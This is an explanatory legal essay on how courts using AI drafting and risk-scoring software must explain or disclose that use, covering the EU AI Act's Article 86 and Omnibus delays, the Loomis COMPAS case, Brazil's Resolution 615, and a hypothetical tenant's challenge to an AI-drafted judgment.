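The European Commission's *Article 86* sets a low threshold for requesting an explanation. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

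Suppose a court used a drafting program in the dispute over the €900 deposit, and the judge signed a judgment for the landlord. To explain the program's role, the court would have to tell the tenant that the program wrote the draft, and probably how much of it the judge changed. The right to the "main elements" gives her less than it seems to, because it covers the elements of the decision, not those of the model. The court could reply that the judgment already contains them, namely the rule on damage, the photographs and the conclusion. The tenant would still not know why the program's draft attributed the scratches to her.

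The European consumer organisation BEUC reads the article more broadly, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should include the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how it reached the outcome. This reading has support in a recital to the Act, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not bind them. But a court that rents its software may not know how the program reached the outcome, and Article 86 does not require the vendor to find out.

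Article 86 also sets no deadline, and it provides for no effect on the judgment if the court refuses to explain. National or EU law may create exceptions. The article applies only where no other EU law grants the same right.

Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Hendrickx expects most AI-assisted judgments to meet both conditions and so be exempt.

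### A right that arrived before the duty to tell people

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act. The dates are now as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including those in courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
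| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A court could therefore argue that, until December 2027, there are legally no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to. The tenant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to Annex III, and that lawmakers who postponed so many provisions by name would have named Article 86 too if they had meant to postpone it. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

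If a company first sold a system before December 2027, the Act as a whole applies to it only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court whose program has not changed in this way could therefore claim that it owes no explanations until then. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this grace period to later copies of the same model, so even a court that buys the program in 2029 might benefit.

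The postponed duties include the ones a litigant needs first. From December 2027, deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign its oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority. Even on the tenant's reading of the dates, her right to an explanation began in August 2026, 16 months before deployers must tell her that such a system is being used.

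### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis knew his COMPAS risk score, but knowing it did little to help him. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating at sentencing and gave him six years in prison.

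Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check the scores, because the vendor, Northpointe, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. He had received the report with his scores and the questions and answers behind them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this was enough, since he could check the answers for mistakes, and upheld the sentence. It also required future reports to include cautions, one of which is that the formula is secret.

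Checking the answers would have let Loomis correct a wrong date for his first arrest, but not find out whether the formula gave that date too much weight or compared him with a suitable group of offenders. The judges could not tell either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

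The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have been an improvement, because Northpointe would have had to show the formula to a court even if Loomis never saw it. However, a judge who receives a formula in private may not notice its flaws. The defendant's expert might notice them, but would still need the judge's permission to see the formula.

### Records without notice in Brazil

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution prohibits systems that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour to provide grounds for judicial decisions. A score like Loomis's would therefore be unlawful there, even if the vendor explained it well.

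Under the resolution, when a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision, the court's internal system must automatically record this for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, but the judge may choose whether to mention it in the decision itself. An auditor could therefore find every judgment written with a faulty program, while the losing party might never learn that a program was involved. The resolution does not bind the Federal Court of Accounts, which uses AssertIA, because that court is outside the judiciary.

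International guidelines call for more openness from judges but are not binding. UNESCO's guidelines, which Hendrickx considers the most concrete, recommend that judges disclose when they use AI tools and how far the output informed the decision, and that they mark AI-generated passages, for instance with quotation marks.

### Asking judges to disclose more

Hendrickx explores turning such guidelines into part of the duty to state reasons. Under her proposal, a judge would give two kinds of additional reasons. "Pragmatic" reasons describe how she used the system:

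- which system and version she used, why, and at what stage of the case
- the system's known limitations and biases
- whether she used its output as background, adopted part of it or copied it word for word
- whether it changed her initial view of the case
- how she checked it, and whether she has had training
- for generative AI, her prompts and the passages that came from the program

"Technical" reasons describe the system itself. Hendrickx would always require a general account of how the system works and, where necessary, an explanation of the specific output. She does not ask judges to reveal their true motives for a decision, which the law does not generally require.

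Hendrickx raises serious objections to her own idea of a stricter duty to give reasons. Judges are not engineers, and even good training is unlikely to enable them to explain a complex model. (The Omnibus has since weakened the Act's training duty, so courts no longer have to guarantee any specific level of knowledge.) Post-hoc explanations may be inaccurate, so a judge could put a false account of the software into an official judgment. Technical detail may bury the reasons that matter to the parties. In Brazil and Mexico, where judges already have a stricter duty to give reasons, litigants often appeal over the reasoning alone. The extra work could use up the time that the software saves. Responsibility could also shift from the companies that build the systems to the judges who have to defend them. Hendrickx leaves open whether the benefits of a stricter duty would outweigh these problems.

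The objection about workload applies to only part of the list. Software can record the program's version, the prompts, the draft and the judge's changes without any effort from her, as Brazil's automatic register does on a smaller scale. The hardest item to record is whether the output changed her mind. She may not know, and asking her afterwards encourages her to say that it didn't. If she entered a provisional view before the program showed its draft, the record would be better evidence than her memory.

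Hendrickx also discusses a proposal by Jennifer Cobbe and co-authors to make automated decisions reviewable. Instead of trying to explain the model, institutions would keep records of the whole process, from the decision to buy a system to its effects. This suits courts that rent opaque software. It also puts most of the work on the institution, which chose the system, rather than on the individual judge.

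### One tenant's challenge

Suppose the tenant wants to contest the judgment that cost her €900. A clerk uploaded the landlord's documents to the drafting program but forgot her email about the scratches. The program generated a draft finding that she had damaged the floor, and the judge signed it.

Her simplest remedy is an ordinary appeal, which need not concern the software. If she relied on the email in her defence and the judgment ignores it, she can argue that the court failed to answer a decisive argument. She might recover her deposit that way, but nobody would find out why the email was missing or whether the same thing had happened to other tenants.

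She must be told about the program before she can challenge its use. No explanation can provide this notice, so someone at the court must have a duty to tell her, preferably before the judgment, while she can still object.

She then needs **the input and the output**. The log would quickly show her that the program never received the email, which she could not learn from the program's own explanation because it would cover only the documents the program had. The European Convention's right to adversarial proceedings might help her, because it requires courts to disclose relevant material in their possession, but Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law that applies it to judicial AI. If the court keeps its logs only for the six months that the AI Act requires, a slow appeal may come too late to use them.

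If an explanation is faithful and names the landlord's photographs as the basis for the finding, the tenant knows which evidence to challenge. But someone has to test the program to find out whether the missing email mattered. An expert might run the file 20 times without the email and 20 times with it. If 18 of the drafts produced without the email favored the landlord, and only 4 of those produced with it did, the omission probably affected the original draft. The expert needs access to the same version of the program for this test, and vendors sometimes withdraw old versions, as Google did during the study of persuadability.

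Most such challenges would end when the tenant needed an expert, because it makes no sense to pay €1,500 to recover €900. An independent test of the program for €20,000 would cost only €50 per case if it served 400 tenants, but Article 86 gives each tenant only a right to ask about the decision in her own case. A tenants' association, a legal aid fund or the court itself would have to commission the test. Regular testing before and during use would be better still, because it does not depend on a litigant to discover the problem.

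Finally, the tenant needs **someone who can change the result**. An appeal judge can do so if the law allows an appeal over such a small sum and the judge reads the file herself instead of getting a second draft from the same program. The AI Act also lets the tenant complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This authority can act against an unlawful system, but it cannot return her deposit. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems used in courts because the Omnibus excludes those systems from the exclusive powers of the EU's AI Office.

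Neither the appeal judge nor the authority is responsible for the clerk's failure to upload one side's evidence. The court would need to name an official who runs the program, can suspend it, and must answer to the court's president or an outside inspector when it fails. That official could use the logs to find the other cases in which the program never received one side's evidence, and tell the people who lost those cases.
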